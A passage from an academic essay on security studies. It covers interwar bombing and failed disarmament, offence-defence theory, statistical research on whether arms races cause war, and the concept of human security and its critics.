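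Bombing does not fit Jervis's definition of the offence-defence balance well, because a bomber cannot take or hold territory. If neither side can protect its cities, each can still punish the other, and the result may be deterrence instead of conquest. According to Overy, Britain and Germany both hoped that the threat of retaliatory bombing would deter an attack.

### Trying to abolish the bomber

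In 1923 a committee of lawyers meeting at The Hague drew up rules that would have made it illegal to attack targets where bombs would plainly destroy civilian lives and property. No government ratified them, although many people treated them as a statement of the law. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, delegates discussed abolishing all military aircraft, outlawing bombers alone, placing all aviation under international control, and creating an international air police. In March 1933 Britain proposed to abolish bombing and limit each country's air force, with 500 aircraft for Britain, 25 for Portugal and none for Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles already barred from having an air force.

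Anyone who wanted to abolish bombers also had to decide what to do about airliners. A large airliner already had the range and carrying capacity needed for bombing, so a country that scrapped its bombers might be vulnerable to one that had kept a big airline. International control of civil aviation would have solved this only if every government trusted the body in charge. The worry was reasonable, since the Heinkel He 111, one of Germany's main bombers in the coming war, grew out of a civilian design, and the German air force could easily adapt the radio beams that guided airliners.

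Overy instead blames the defeat of the proposals on the British government and the Royal Air Force (RAF), which wanted to keep using bombers to police what they called "outlying regions", meaning parts of the empire. Other delegations saw that Britain was asking for a rule that would bind everyone else, and the proposal lapsed. The German delegation, which by then represented Hitler, argued that without an agreement Germany had to rearm in the air.

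A treaty is unlikely to have restrained Hitler for long. But Britain's exception shows that its plan was meant to protect people in London from bombing, at least on paper, and not people on the edges of the empire.

The major naval powers agreed to limit their fleets in 1922. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States promised not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific, so each would have had trouble attacking the other near home. Maiolo's introduction to this part of the Oxford volume helps explain why the same approach failed for aircraft. Large warships took three to six years to build, but a highly industrialised country could expand its air force quickly once a war had begun. Peacetime limits on aircraft would therefore have favoured the United States and the British and French empires, as the German, Italian and Japanese governments understood.

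### Obsolete aircraft and bad estimates

Germany began serious air rearmament in 1934 and announced it a year later. Every government had a defensive reason for joining the race. Bombers from neighbouring countries could reach much of Germany, and Britain wanted bombers to deter Germany. Air forces grew from a few hundred aircraft to thousands.

Governments competed on the quality of their aircraft as well as the number. Manufacturers could often design and test a new aircraft in less than two years, so a government that bought too early ended up with a large force of obsolete machines. Mussolini wanted an air force that looked impressive, and in 1940 Italy still relied heavily on biplanes and light bombers. Half of France's aircraft were biplanes in 1938. Germany avoided mass-producing its early models and built trainers while its designers worked on better aircraft. Of the 10,675 aircraft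 it built between 1933 and April 1937, 6,228 were trainers.

Foreigners found German air strength hard to judge. Malcolm Christie, a former British air attaché in Berlin, counted trainers and transports as fighters and bombers in the reports he sent to London in 1935. Winston Churchill saw the reports and used the alarming figures to press for faster rearmament. British estimates had become fairly accurate by the late 1930s, but American ones had not. In 1939 the American attachés in Berlin credited Germany with at least 14,500 front-line aircraft, about four times the true figure of 3,609. In January 1941 American air intelligence put German production at 48,000 aircraft a year, but Germany built 11,776 that year. The analysts had assumed, among other things, that a German factory produced as much as an American one with the same floor space.

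The US Army Air Corps had its own interest in high figures because they strengthened its case for more aircraft. Overy suspects they also help explain why President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft. German intelligence underestimated British production, partly because it had trouble identifying the "shadow factories" that the British had equipped to switch from civilian to military work. In 1940 Britain built about 15,000 aircraft and Germany 10,247.

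The United States overestimated a rival's bomber force again in the 1950s. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few long-range bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence then forecast that the Soviet Union could have as many as 800 such bombers by 1960, and Congress voted more money for B-52 bombers than President Eisenhower had requested. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped show that this "bomber gap" did not exist. In 1960 the Soviet force numbered fewer than 200. Mahnken cites work by Albert Wohlstetter, who found that the United States had also substantially underestimated some Soviet programmes.

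### How fighters and radar changed the balance

Bombers had seemed unstoppable largely because defenders did not know where the bombers were. Fighters had to patrol constantly, or wait on the ground until someone heard or saw the enemy, which might leave them too little time to climb. Listening devices could pick up engine noise but not measure speed or height. Radar gave defenders earlier warning and a much better idea of where to send their fighters. By the late 1930s, defenders also had fast monoplanes, such as the Hawker Hurricane, that could catch a bomber.

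All the major powers were working on radar. Italian researchers were ahead in some respects, but the Italian air force took little interest. Britain did more than the others to build a system around radar, connecting radar stations, fighters and anti-aircraft guns through a national communications network. From 1936 Britain gave air defence priority over bombers, a policy Neville Chamberlain did much to promote.

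In the summer of 1940 this system withstood the German air force. But a few weeks earlier, German aircraft had helped tanks and infantry to overrun France, where the RAF could do little because it had given almost no thought to supporting an army. Offence therefore had the advantage in France and defence in Britain, even though the aircraft were much the same.

The start of the war also fits poorly with the view that belief in offence produces a rush to strike first. Jervis notes that in 1939 only the air forces gave governments on the Western Front any incentive to strike first, and that they were too weak for the grand plans imagined for them. The governments at war accepted Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb cities, and London, Paris and Berlin escaped the expected raids for months, although Warsaw was bombed. According to Maiolo, German planners had never meant to use their air force for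 a knock-out blow. Fear of the bomber had influenced which weapons governments bought more than when they went to war.

### What the bombers did to people

By realist standards, Britain's defences succeeded in 1940 because the state survived. But German bombers could still reach British cities at night, when fighters rarely found them, and they killed more than 40,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941.

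In *The Bombing War*, Overy estimates that bombing killed about 600,000 civilians in Europe, roughly 350,000 of them in Germany. Some older estimates approach 600,000 for Germany alone. The dead are hard to count because raids destroyed records and many cities were full of refugees and forced labourers. Propaganda also distorted the figures. The Nazi government claimed that the bombing of Dresden killed 200,000 people, but a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that it killed no more than 25,000. For Japan, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated about 330,000 civilian deaths, including those from the two atomic bombs, and other estimates are higher.

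Overy finds that the British chiefs of staff and Air Ministry considered attacks on civilian targets illegal. In the 1930s the RAF planned to attack oil, transport, steel and chemicals. But many of these targets were in or near cities, and British doctrine also aimed at the morale of the people who worked in them. American instructors taught that modern countries were vulnerable because their industries and services depended so closely on one another. In 1938 the British Air Staff compared types of bomber by the cost of dropping 4,000 tons of bombs, without considering where the bombs would land. It calculated that this would take 896 heavy bombers costing £47 million or 3,584 medium bombers costing £79 million.

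Most of the RAF's bombs landed far from their targets. The RAF had neglected bombsights and electronic navigation. The Butt Report, a 1941 British study of aerial photographs, found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Bombers could still hit a city when they could not hit a factory, and in February 1942 the RAF made the morale of German industrial workers its main objective. British civilians had not given way under bombing, but the RAF had already persuaded itself that Germans would, because they lacked "moral fibre".

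Nobody can say how many of these deaths the arms race caused. Hitler would probably have gone to war without heavy bombers, and some historians argue that Allied bombing saved lives elsewhere by shortening the war. But by 1939 the race had given governments large air forces, factories to expand them, and a theory of how to use them that no one had properly tested.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

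One objection to Jervis's theory is that governments need to know the offence-defence balance before a war but often learn it only by fighting. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes several ways of measuring it. Some scholars compare what an attacker and a defender must each spend, which critics call impossible to measure. Others count the attacker's casualties for each defender lost or for each unit of territory taken, but those figures exist only after fighting begins. Supporters of the theory can answer that a government's decisions depend on what it *believes* the balance to be, and that historians can study beliefs. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory more useful to historians than to a government deciding what to build.

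The more damaging objection is that most weapons serve both attack and defence. A common rule of thumb is that mobility helps the attacker and firepower helps the defender. Keir Lieber, whose work Blagden discusses, replied that defenders also need mobility to bring up reserves, and attackers also need firepower to break through. Lieber also examined Prussia's wars of 1864 to 1871 and Germany's decisions to go to war in 1914 and 1939. He concluded that in each case leaders chose war to improve their country's position and used whatever technology they had.

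Glaser replies that attack is easier at some times than at others, that this must affect how likely war is, and that offensive realists assume this variation away. Shiping Tang suggests judging a state's whole posture instead of its individual weapons. An observer can learn very little about a state's plans from one tank, but more from a thousand tanks near a border with fuel and bridging equipment.

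Blagden takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the offence-defence balance affects whether a state that already has a reason to attack expects to succeed. He does not think it makes states hostile or lets them prove they are friendly. The events of 1940 fit this view well. Germany's reasons for wanting to defeat Britain had nothing to do with radar, but the Channel, the British navy and British fighters made an invasion look unlikely to succeed. Blagden's version is less ambitious than Jervis's because it treats human skill and geography as part of the balance, so nobody can assess the balance without knowing who is fighting whom, and where.

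Being able to tell offensive from defensive weapons may also build less trust than Jervis hoped. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, including one that hopes to expand later. Buying them therefore proves little, and a peaceful state has to make a large and perhaps dangerous concession to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when the two kinds of weapon can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Britain's fighters illustrate the difficulty, since Britain also meant to bomb Germany but would have wanted fighters either way.

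Jervis's partial answer is that trust matters less where defence is strong, because a state that is hard to conquer can live with some doubt about its neighbours. Rosato rejects this answer altogether and argues that structural realism explains the security dilemma better than offence-defence theory does.

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that easier attack makes the world worse. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this is only partly true. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. If the attacker has *a* units of arms and the defender has *d*, the attacker's chance of winning is

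*ma* / (*ma* + *d*)

where *m* measures the advantage of offence. With equal arms, the attacker wins half the time if *m* is 1, and three-quarters of the time if *m* is 3.

When *m* is very low, peace is cheap because a small force is enough to deter an attack. As *m* rises, deterrence takes more arms, and eventually the states cannot afford enough of them and go to war. Once *m* passes 1, further increases help. Striking first now matters more than having the larger force, so states spend less on arms, and wars end sooner. Bressler and colleagues assume that each military operation has a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another, so a war takes eleven operations on average when *m* is 0.1, two when it is 1, and only 1.1 when it is 10. The states' welfare is therefore U-shaped. They do best when defence is very strong and worst somewhere in the middle, and they recover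 part of the loss when offence is very strong.

One historical example is China's Warring States period, which lasted more than two centuries. The fighting ended when better siege technology and military organisation helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years.

Bressler and colleagues urge caution because leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of attrition, as Germany did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941. They also think uniting by agreement is better than uniting by conquest. A further problem from a human-security perspective is that the model measures the welfare of states. The losing state scores zero from then on whether the winner spares its people or massacres them, so the model cannot show whether quicker wars are better for the people caught up in them.

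## Whether arms races lead to war

Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when war broke out in 1914, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". Mahnken and colleagues note that his view was typical of liberals between the wars. The spiral model supports a weaker claim, that rivals who arm against each other should fight more often than similar rivals who do not. The deterrence model predicts the opposite, because each side's weapons increase the losses the other would suffer if it attacked. Huntington thought that each prediction could hold for different races, and that some races took the place of a war.

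### A race instead of a war

If two states disagree about how strong each should be, they can settle the matter by building weapons instead of fighting. France challenged the British navy for twenty-five years without the two countries going to war over it, and gave up in the 1860s, once Britain had shown that it could and would keep a lead of three ships to two.

Huntington expected the danger of war to be greatest near the start of a race. A state that sees a challenger catching up may attack while it is still ahead. After 1898, Germans repeatedly feared that the British would "Copenhagen" their new fleet, as they had seized Denmark's in 1807. If the threatened state does nothing for years and then rearms in a hurry, the challenger may attack before it loses what it has gained. If neither attack happens, each government comes to expect the other's regular increases, and a bargain or a quiet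 surrender becomes more likely than war.

He also thought races in quality were safer than races in numbers, because races in numbers place a heavier burden on civilians. Governments in such races stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the burden, and eventually the public may prefer even war to continuing the race. Chile came close to this point in its race with Argentina. In 1901 its president told the American minister that Chile must either "make use of her armaments or reduce them". The two countries chose to reduce them, agreeing in 1902 to limit their navies and send their boundary disputes to arbitration.

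Rivals in a race over quality tend to stay roughly level, because scientists working separately on the same problem often solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and, by Huntington's reckoning, a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. He believed equality made war less likely. In 1958 he suggested that such a race might be "a most desirable form of competition" for the superpowers, since the likely alternative was limited war.

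Huntington listed thirteen races, beginning with the Anglo-French naval race of 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors added how each had ended. Five had ended in war, after about five years on average. Three had ended in an arms agreement after about eleven years, four had petered out after about twenty, and the nuclear race was still going on.

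A war cuts an arms race short, so races that end in war will tend to be short whatever caused the war. This could make long races look safer in these figures than they are. Four of the five wars were also parts of the Second World War. A proper test needs to include more cases and compare rivals who raced with rivals who did not.

### Counting disputes that became wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, made this comparison for serious disputes between major powers, meaning confrontations in which at least one side threatened or used force. He asked how often a dispute turned into a war when the two sides had been in an arms race beforehand, and how often when they had not. His results were so one-sided that other scholars soon tried to refute them. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the comparison with different rules, and Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and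 Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement. The table gives Wallace's main count and one count from each of the other two studies.

| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from the world wars. Wallace treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so a war between two allies and three others would produce six cases. Erich Weede, among others, objected in 1980 that such cases were not independent. Wallace also counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the world war was nearly over and neither government's decision had much to do with an arms race between them. Diehl combined the pairs that belonged to the same dispute.

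The critics also objected to how Wallace identified a race. He fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending, estimated how fast it was growing just before the dispute, and multiplied the two growth rates. Two states whose spending was growing by 10 per cent a year would score 100, but so would a pair with growth rates of 50 and 2 per cent, although only one of them was arming quickly. Diehl instead required both sides to have increased their spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute.

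With these changes, the gap almost disappeared. If arms races had made no difference, about two of the thirteen disputes that followed a race in Diehl's data would have led to war, and three did. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. Nine of his twelve wars also began without a prior arms race.

Sample applied Diehl's measure of arms races to a larger set of disputes. The 53 disputes that followed an arms race produced fourteen wars, when about six would be expected if arms races made no difference. If the disputes were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in ten thousand. The true probability is higher because the same pairs of states quarrel repeatedly, so the disputes are not entirely independent. The link between arms races and war also held when Sample used another critic's measure, tried different sets of disputes,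 or removed the disputed world-war cases.

She also found that the results depend on how long after a dispute researchers keep looking for war. In many disputes that both Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without war, the countries were at war with each other within five years. Counting these later wars makes arms races look more dangerous than considering each dispute on its own, but the extra five years also allow more time for other causes to lead to war.

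Sample's figures still fall far short of supporting Grey's "inevitably". Nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no race before them. Wallace was cautious too, although his figures were much starker. He concluded that arms races were at least an early warning that a dispute might escalate, and suggested that they might also help cause the escalation.

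### The disputes that never happened

All three counts include only cases in which a dispute began, so they leave out any confrontation that weapons prevented. This is a serious problem for testing deterrence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred pairs of rivals have arms races and another hundred do not. Among the racers, deterrence works so well that only twenty pairs have a dispute, but these are the most bitter enemies, and six of them go to war. Among the others, sixty pairs have a dispute and nine go to war. The racers have fewer wars, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would find that 30 per cent became wars after a race and 15 per cent without one, and might conclude that racing doubled the danger.

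In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) designed their study to avoid this problem by identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They studied pairs of "strategic rivals", states that regarded each other as threatening competitors, between 1816 and 1993. If the deterrence model were right, arms races should have been followed by fewer disputes, but Gibler and colleagues found more disputes and more wars. The pattern also held in a statistical model that treated the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps.

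This is stronger evidence against deterrence than the earlier studies could give, but it comes from rivals, and rivalry might itself explain much of the outcome. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl studied data from 1816 to 2000 and concluded in 2011 that the danger lay mainly in races between established rivals. Sample disagreed in 2012, after finding that mutual build-ups made war more likely between rivals and non-rivals alike, using three different definitions of a rival. The disagreement matters because if rivalry accounts for most of the danger, a treaty that stopped the build-up but left the quarrel alone might do little to prevent war.

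### Why the cause is hard to isolate

A government that expects a war will arm for it, so its buildup appears in the data before the war, just as it would if the buildup had caused the war. Researchers therefore cannot rule out reverse causation by showing that the buildup came first.

The same dispute can also cause both the arms race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by asking for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if weapons made a government more willing to fight, and indirect if they frightened a neighbour into a confrontation that later became a war. It would be spurious if two states armed and eventually fought because they wanted the same province. Toby Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* makes this last possibility hard to dismiss.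 He found that races were most likely where states were competing over things they cared about greatly, and states also fight over such things.

Researchers can try to control for rivalry and the stakes, but they cannot observe how badly each government wanted the province or how strongly it expected to fight. They often cannot tell whether the two sides were responding to each other. Two neighbours whose military budgets rise together may both be preparing against a third country, and the measures in the table would still count this as an arms race.

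The 1930s show how an arms race can affect a war it did not cause. Hitler wanted to conquer territory in Eastern Europe before any other country raced against him. According to Maiolo's essay in History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, he hoped that Britain and France would not respond while Germany pulled ahead. They began to respond in 1935–36, intending to arm just enough to deter him and bring him to negotiate. By 1939 Hitler had accepted that his rivals had greater resources and that time was against him, and he decided to risk a general war by attacking Poland.

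Maiolo concludes that both plans failed. The race denied Hitler military supremacy but did not deter him, because he preferred fighting soon to falling further behind. The case closely fits Huntington's second danger. A statistical table would record it as a race followed by a war, which is accurate but is little help in judging what would have happened if Britain and France had not raced. Hitler might have attacked later and from a stronger position. Maiolo thinks that political conflicts drive both arms races and wars, and that staying out of a race can be as dangerous as joining one.

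### What newer data add

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro examined what happens when a country spends more on its military, using 75 years of data on spending and armed conflict in 161 countries. They found that higher spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and reduced it slightly in the long run. These findings modestly support deterrence.

It does not directly contradict Gibler and colleagues. A country can raise its spending without any rival responding, and a small state making itself harder to invade is different from two enemies matching each other's missiles. The data also start in 1948, after the two world wars that strongly influenced Wallace's results and after nuclear weapons had changed relations between the largest powers. Both findings could be true if spending deters on average but is dangerous when a determined enemy matches it.

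All these studies depend on figures that are less reliable than they look. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Arms*, warn that gaps and errors in military spending records threaten the validity of existing findings, and they have assembled a larger dataset to address this. Even perfect spending data would miss some races in quality, such as the one the *Dreadnought* set off. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a dataset, published in April 2026, that may help. The dataset records when every state adopted each of 31 weapons technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles. Researchers could use it to test Huntington's claim that races in quality are safer, which the spending studies have barely examined.

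On current evidence, arms races between rivals tend to go with a higher risk of war. The risk is perhaps two or three times as high in the simple counts by Diehl and Sample, and Wallace's twentyfold difference was far too large. Nobody has yet shown how much of the extra risk comes from the race itself. But Gibler and colleagues found more disputes after races, when they should have found fewer if racing usually deterred rivals.

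### Whether arming was the mistake

An arms race that makes war more likely may still be a government's best option. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) therefore asked whether a build-up was the best available way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests, given its situation. If it was, he called the arming rational, even if it provoked a war. If a better policy was available, he called the arming suboptimal. He considers suboptimal races the dangerous ones because they make war unnecessarily likely.

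British and French rearmament against Hitler looks rational by this test, although war followed. Germany's naval buildup before 1914 looks irrational. Tirpitz justified it with his "risk theory". He argued that Germany could have a smaller fleet than Britain's, as long as it could do enough damage to leave even a victorious Britain too weak to face France and Russia. Britain would then avoid a fight.

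The plan depended on France and Russia remaining threats to Britain. Huntington points out that the German fleet helped drive Britain towards both countries, which removed the threat that was supposed to make Britain cautious. It was also doubtful whether a smaller German fleet could do that much damage to a larger British one.

Germany could also have put its army first, but it did so only after 1911. In the first decade of the century, the cost of the fleet prevented any substantial increase in the army. A smaller navy would have left more money for soldiers and given Britain less reason to side with France. A larger army may not have been the best policy, because it might have alarmed France and Russia sooner. But the fleet was about the worst use of the money, because it strengthened the coalition against Germany.

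The Anglo-German naval race probably did not start the First World War. It had slackened after 1912, and the crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans. Brose considers German fear of Russian armaments and British fear of the German fleet major contributors to the war's outbreak and spread. The fleet contributed most clearly to the spread, because it helped make Britain an enemy of Germany. Germany's naval programme could therefore have been a serious mistake even if it was not the immediate cause of the war.

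Glaser examined this case along with the German army, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and American nuclear forces in the Cold War. He thinks arming can be sensible, but according to Thomas Pankratz's review for BMLV, the Austrian defence ministry, he concluded that nearly all the states had armed suboptimally. Pankratz accepts most of the reasoning but doubts how far it applies today, because the cases involve great powers of roughly similar strength, and Glaser offers little guidance to small and middle-sized states.

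Hindsight also complicates the judgment. A historian knows that Britain made agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, but in 1898 Tirpitz was betting that it would not. The verdict also depends on which goals the judge considers legitimate. Someone who thinks Germany was entitled to seek world power will judge the fleet less harshly than someone who thinks it should have sought only safety. Even so, Glaser's question is more useful to a government than the statistics, because a government has to choose among the policies open to it, and the statistics describe only the average case.

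### What a count of wars leaves out

The best policy for a state may still kill a great many of its people, and most of this research would not show how many. Many of the studies draw on the Correlates of War project, which normally counts a conflict between states as a war once about 1,000 combatants have died in battle. Civilian deaths do not count towards this threshold. A border war that barely passes it counts as one war, and so does each pair of enemies in a world war. According to figures printed with the 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay, the First World War killed about 8 million soldiers and 6.6 million civilians, and the Second killed 15 million soldiers and between 26 and 34 million civilians.

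Benmelech and Monteiro are an exception because they also measured how deadly the wars were. They found that higher military spending greatly increased battlefield casualties but only modestly reduced the chance of conflict. The increase in casualties can offset the lower chance of war. If a build-up cuts the chance of war from 10 to 9 per cent but raises the likely number of deaths in such a war from 50,000 to 60,000, expected deaths rise from 5,000 to 5,400. A study that recorded only whether war broke out would show the lower chance of war but not the rise in expected deaths.

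Huntington's list also omits peacetime losses. He includes the race between Argentina and Chile among those that ended peacefully, but while it lasted, both governments neglected public works to pay for guns and ships from Europe.

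## Human security: what it means and what its critics say

In 1994 UNDP proposed treating peacetime losses like those in Argentina and Chile as failures of security. The idea came largely from Mahbub ul Haq, a former finance minister of Pakistan and the chief architect of the agency's *Human Development Report*. Gasper (2020) writes that Haq had already tried to humanise debates about economic development and wanted to do the same for debates about security.

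The Cold War had just ended, and only three of the 82 armed conflicts that UNDP counted between 1989 and 1992 were between states. UNDP's field offices asked people around the world what made them feel secure. A shoe-mender in Thailand talked about having enough food for the children, and a schoolgirl in Ghana talked about being able to walk at night without being raped. A pupil in Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded in 1990, asked how people could feel secure in a country at war.

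### Seven kinds of security

UNDP defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and as protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions in the patterns of daily life". It distinguished this from human development, which widens people's choices. People are secure if they can make those choices safely and expect to still have them tomorrow. A family whose income has doubled in ten years is still not secure if one illness could ruin it.

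UNDP's report revived two older phrases, "freedom from fear" and "freedom from want". In 1945 the American secretary of state had told his government that peace required both. UNDP thought that governments had since concentrated on the first, and it listed seven kinds of security to restore the balance.

| Kind of security | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Economic | A basic income, from work or a public safety net |
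| Food | Access to enough food |
| Health | Protection from disease, and access to care |
| Environmental | Clean water and air, usable land, safety from disasters |
| Personal | Safety from physical violence |
| Community | Safe membership of a family, ethnic group or other community |
| Political | Basic human rights |

This scheme lists war between states, the main subject of the realist literature, as one threat to personal security, between torture and ethnic violence.

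One of UNDP's two complaints about arms spending was the cost. Developing countries spent about $125 billion on their armed forces in 1992. UNDP estimated that 12 per cent of that would have paid for primary health care for everyone, including immunisation and safe water, and another 4 per cent for universal primary education and halving adult illiteracy.

The other complaint was that armies often made people less safe. Developing countries had about twenty soldiers for every physician, and many had used those soldiers against their own people. UNDP suggested the ratio of military to social spending as a warning sign. In 1980 Iraq's military spending was eight times its spending on health and education, and Somalia's was five times its own.

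Some of UNDP's evidence for human security is weaker than it looks. UNDP wrote that people in developing countries were 33 times as likely to die of social neglect as in a war of external aggression, but the comparison leaves out any attacks that armed forces deterred. UNDP also observed that Costa Rica, Botswana and Mauritius, which spent little on defence, had protected their sovereignty better than Iraq, Myanmar and Somalia. But countries with dangerous neighbours or rebellions tend to spend more, so the danger may explain the spending. Botswana, for example, founded an army in 1977 because of raids from Rhodesia.

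### From a report to a UN resolution

Japan's government took up the idea and sponsored an independent Commission on Human Security, led by Sadako Ogata, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, and the economist Amartya Sen. *Human Security Now* (2003), its report, defined the aim as protecting "the vital core of all human lives" from threats that are both severe and widespread. The commissioners declined to list what belongs to the core, because people in different societies consider different things vital. They wanted institutions to protect people, but they also wanted to empower people to protect themselves.

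Ogata and Sen's commission was more careful about the state than UNDP had been. It called the state "the fundamental purveyor of security" but added that states often fail in this duty and sometimes threaten their own people. It held that neither human security nor state security can last long without the other.

Many governments still suspected that human security would give powerful countries an excuse to interfere. The United Nations reported that some speakers at a General Assembly debate in June 2012 insisted that human security must never involve force, and that many wanted no link with the "responsibility to protect". Under that doctrine, other states may act, with force as a last resort, when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities.

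In September 2012, the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (resolution 66/290) affirmed that all individuals are entitled to freedom from fear and from want. But it also ruled out the threat or use of force, created no new legal obligations and left governments with the main responsibility for their citizens. Other countries were to help only when a government asked. The resolution thus treated human security, which had begun partly as a criticism of states, as an approach for assisting them.

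Before the Covid-19 pandemic, people were on average healthier and richer than ever, yet more than six in seven felt moderately or very insecure. UNDP's *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* (2022) attributed much of this insecurity to a pattern of development that damages the planet and increases inequality. ("Anthropocene" is a proposed name for the age in which humans alter the whole planet.) The report added solidarity between peoples to protection and empowerment, on the ground that no country can deal with a pandemic or a changing climate alone.

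### The argument behind it

The case for human security starts from the claim that people are what ultimately matters. Secure borders are valuable because they protect the people who live behind them, and the state is a means to that end. Realists have little reason to object to this starting point, since Thomas Hobbes, whom many of them regard as a founder, thought that people needed a sovereign to protect them from one another.

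A state can fail, or turn on the people it is supposed to protect. *Promoting Security*, a chapter from the report of the Commission on Global Governance, lists Rwanda, Cambodia and El Salvador among countries where internal violence caused enormous suffering. It concludes that people's security can collapse without any external threat to a state's territory or sovereignty. If so, a state can be secure while its people are not, which makes its security a poor measure of theirs.

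This reasoning seems sound, but it proves less than some of its supporters want. It does not show that people can do without a secure state, or how much of a state's security a government should give up to build clinics.

Some people would also reject the starting point, because they think a nation or a culture has a value beyond its value to its present members. A soldier who dies for his country's independence may well agree with them. A defender of human security can reasonably answer that living under a government of one's own choosing is part of a person's dignity, though dignity is much harder to measure than deaths.

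### Violence alone, or hunger and disease as well

*The Insecurity of Human Security* (Roznai, 2015) describes the concept as shifting the focus of protection from the state to individuals and extending the list of threats beyond military ones. A government can accept the first change without the second. In the 1990s, Canada and Norway favoured a narrow version that dealt mainly with violence and campaigned on issues such as landmines and child soldiers. Japan preferred the broad version, which includes hunger, disease and repression.

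The broad version of human security covers far more deaths than the narrow one. The Commission on Human Security estimated that violence killed more than 800,000 people a year, while accidents and illness caused more than 22 million preventable deaths in 2001. Supporters of the narrow version can accept these figures but reply that health ministries already deal with disease, and that calling it a security problem does not provide the means to prevent it.

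The two are also hard to separate in practice. If a militia wrecks a water plant and children die of cholera, violence caused the deaths, but a doctor would record cholera as the cause. Gasper and Gómez (2015) describe the attempt to divide security into compartments as "ultimately unsuccessful".

The choice between the narrow and broad versions of human security matters a great deal for arms races. In the invented case of Arlen and Borra, none of the 7,840 people who died in Arlen died by violence, so the narrow version would count none of these deaths.

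### Attempts to measure it

Gary King and Christopher Murray proposed one of the more exact measures of human security in 2001. They set a minimum level for each of several basic parts of life, such as income, health, education and political freedom, and classed anyone below any of these levels as in "generalised poverty". They defined a person's human security as the number of years that person can expect to live outside generalised poverty.

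Suppose a woman of 30 can expect 40 more years of life. Her health will fall below the minimum in six of those years and her income in ten, including four years when both do. She will spend 12 years in generalised poverty, which leaves 28 years of human security. A one-in-ten chance of dying immediately in a war would reduce this to about 25. Now suppose that her government buys missiles to deter the war and closes clinics to pay for them, reducing her 28 years to 26 before the risk of war is counted. To leave her no worse off, the missiles would have to cut her chance of dying in the war from 10 per cent to about 3.

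The method lets an analyst measure the harm from a war and from a closed clinic on the same scale, which is necessary for judging an arms race. Its obvious gap is that it counts violence only if it kills someone or pushes them below one of the minimum levels. A well-paid, healthy woman who is afraid to leave her house therefore counts as having lost nothing.

Taylor Owen suggested in 2004 that analysts should include threats based on their severity, whatever their cause. A flood would qualify if it endangered the vital core of people's lives, and a minor border clash might not. This approach keeps the breadth of UNDP's list but leaves out its trivial cases. Somebody still has to set the threshold for severity, and a ministry that wants a larger budget may argue for one that suits it.

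The *Human Security Report*, which Andrew Mack's team at the University of British Columbia first published in 2005, used the narrow definition of human security and counted deaths from political violence. *What is human security?*, an introductory text for the report, calls the broad concept useful for advocacy but of limited use for analysing policy. Mack's team found that the average armed conflict killed about 38,000 people in 1950 and 600 in 2002. The team also commissioned counts of fighting in which no government took part, which most earlier datasets had omitted.

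But counts of this sort omit people who die of hunger or disease because of a war, and these may be most of the dead. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had led to 5.4 million excess deaths by 2007, mostly from such causes. A later edition of the *Human Security Report* argued that this estimate was far too high because it assumed too low a normal death rate. Nobody had reliable figures for that rate, so the estimate is less certain than a narrower count would be.

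UNDP instead measured how insecure people feel. Its index combines seventeen variables from the World Values Survey and covers 74 countries and territories with about 81 per cent of the world's people. Some variables record worries and others record experiences. Oddly, worrying about a war adds one-ninth to the score, while having gone without enough food in the past year adds only one-fifteenth. The index is good evidence that prosperity has not made people feel safe, but much weaker evidence of how much danger they are in.

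### Too vague, or human rights under another name

The best-known criticism is still Roland Paris's in *Human Security* (2001), which calls the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". His practical objection is that the concept covers unemployment, malaria and genocide without ranking them, so it cannot help a minister decide how to spend £100 million. Researchers who want to know whether poverty causes war must first separate the two, because the concept treats poverty, disease and war all as parts of human insecurity.

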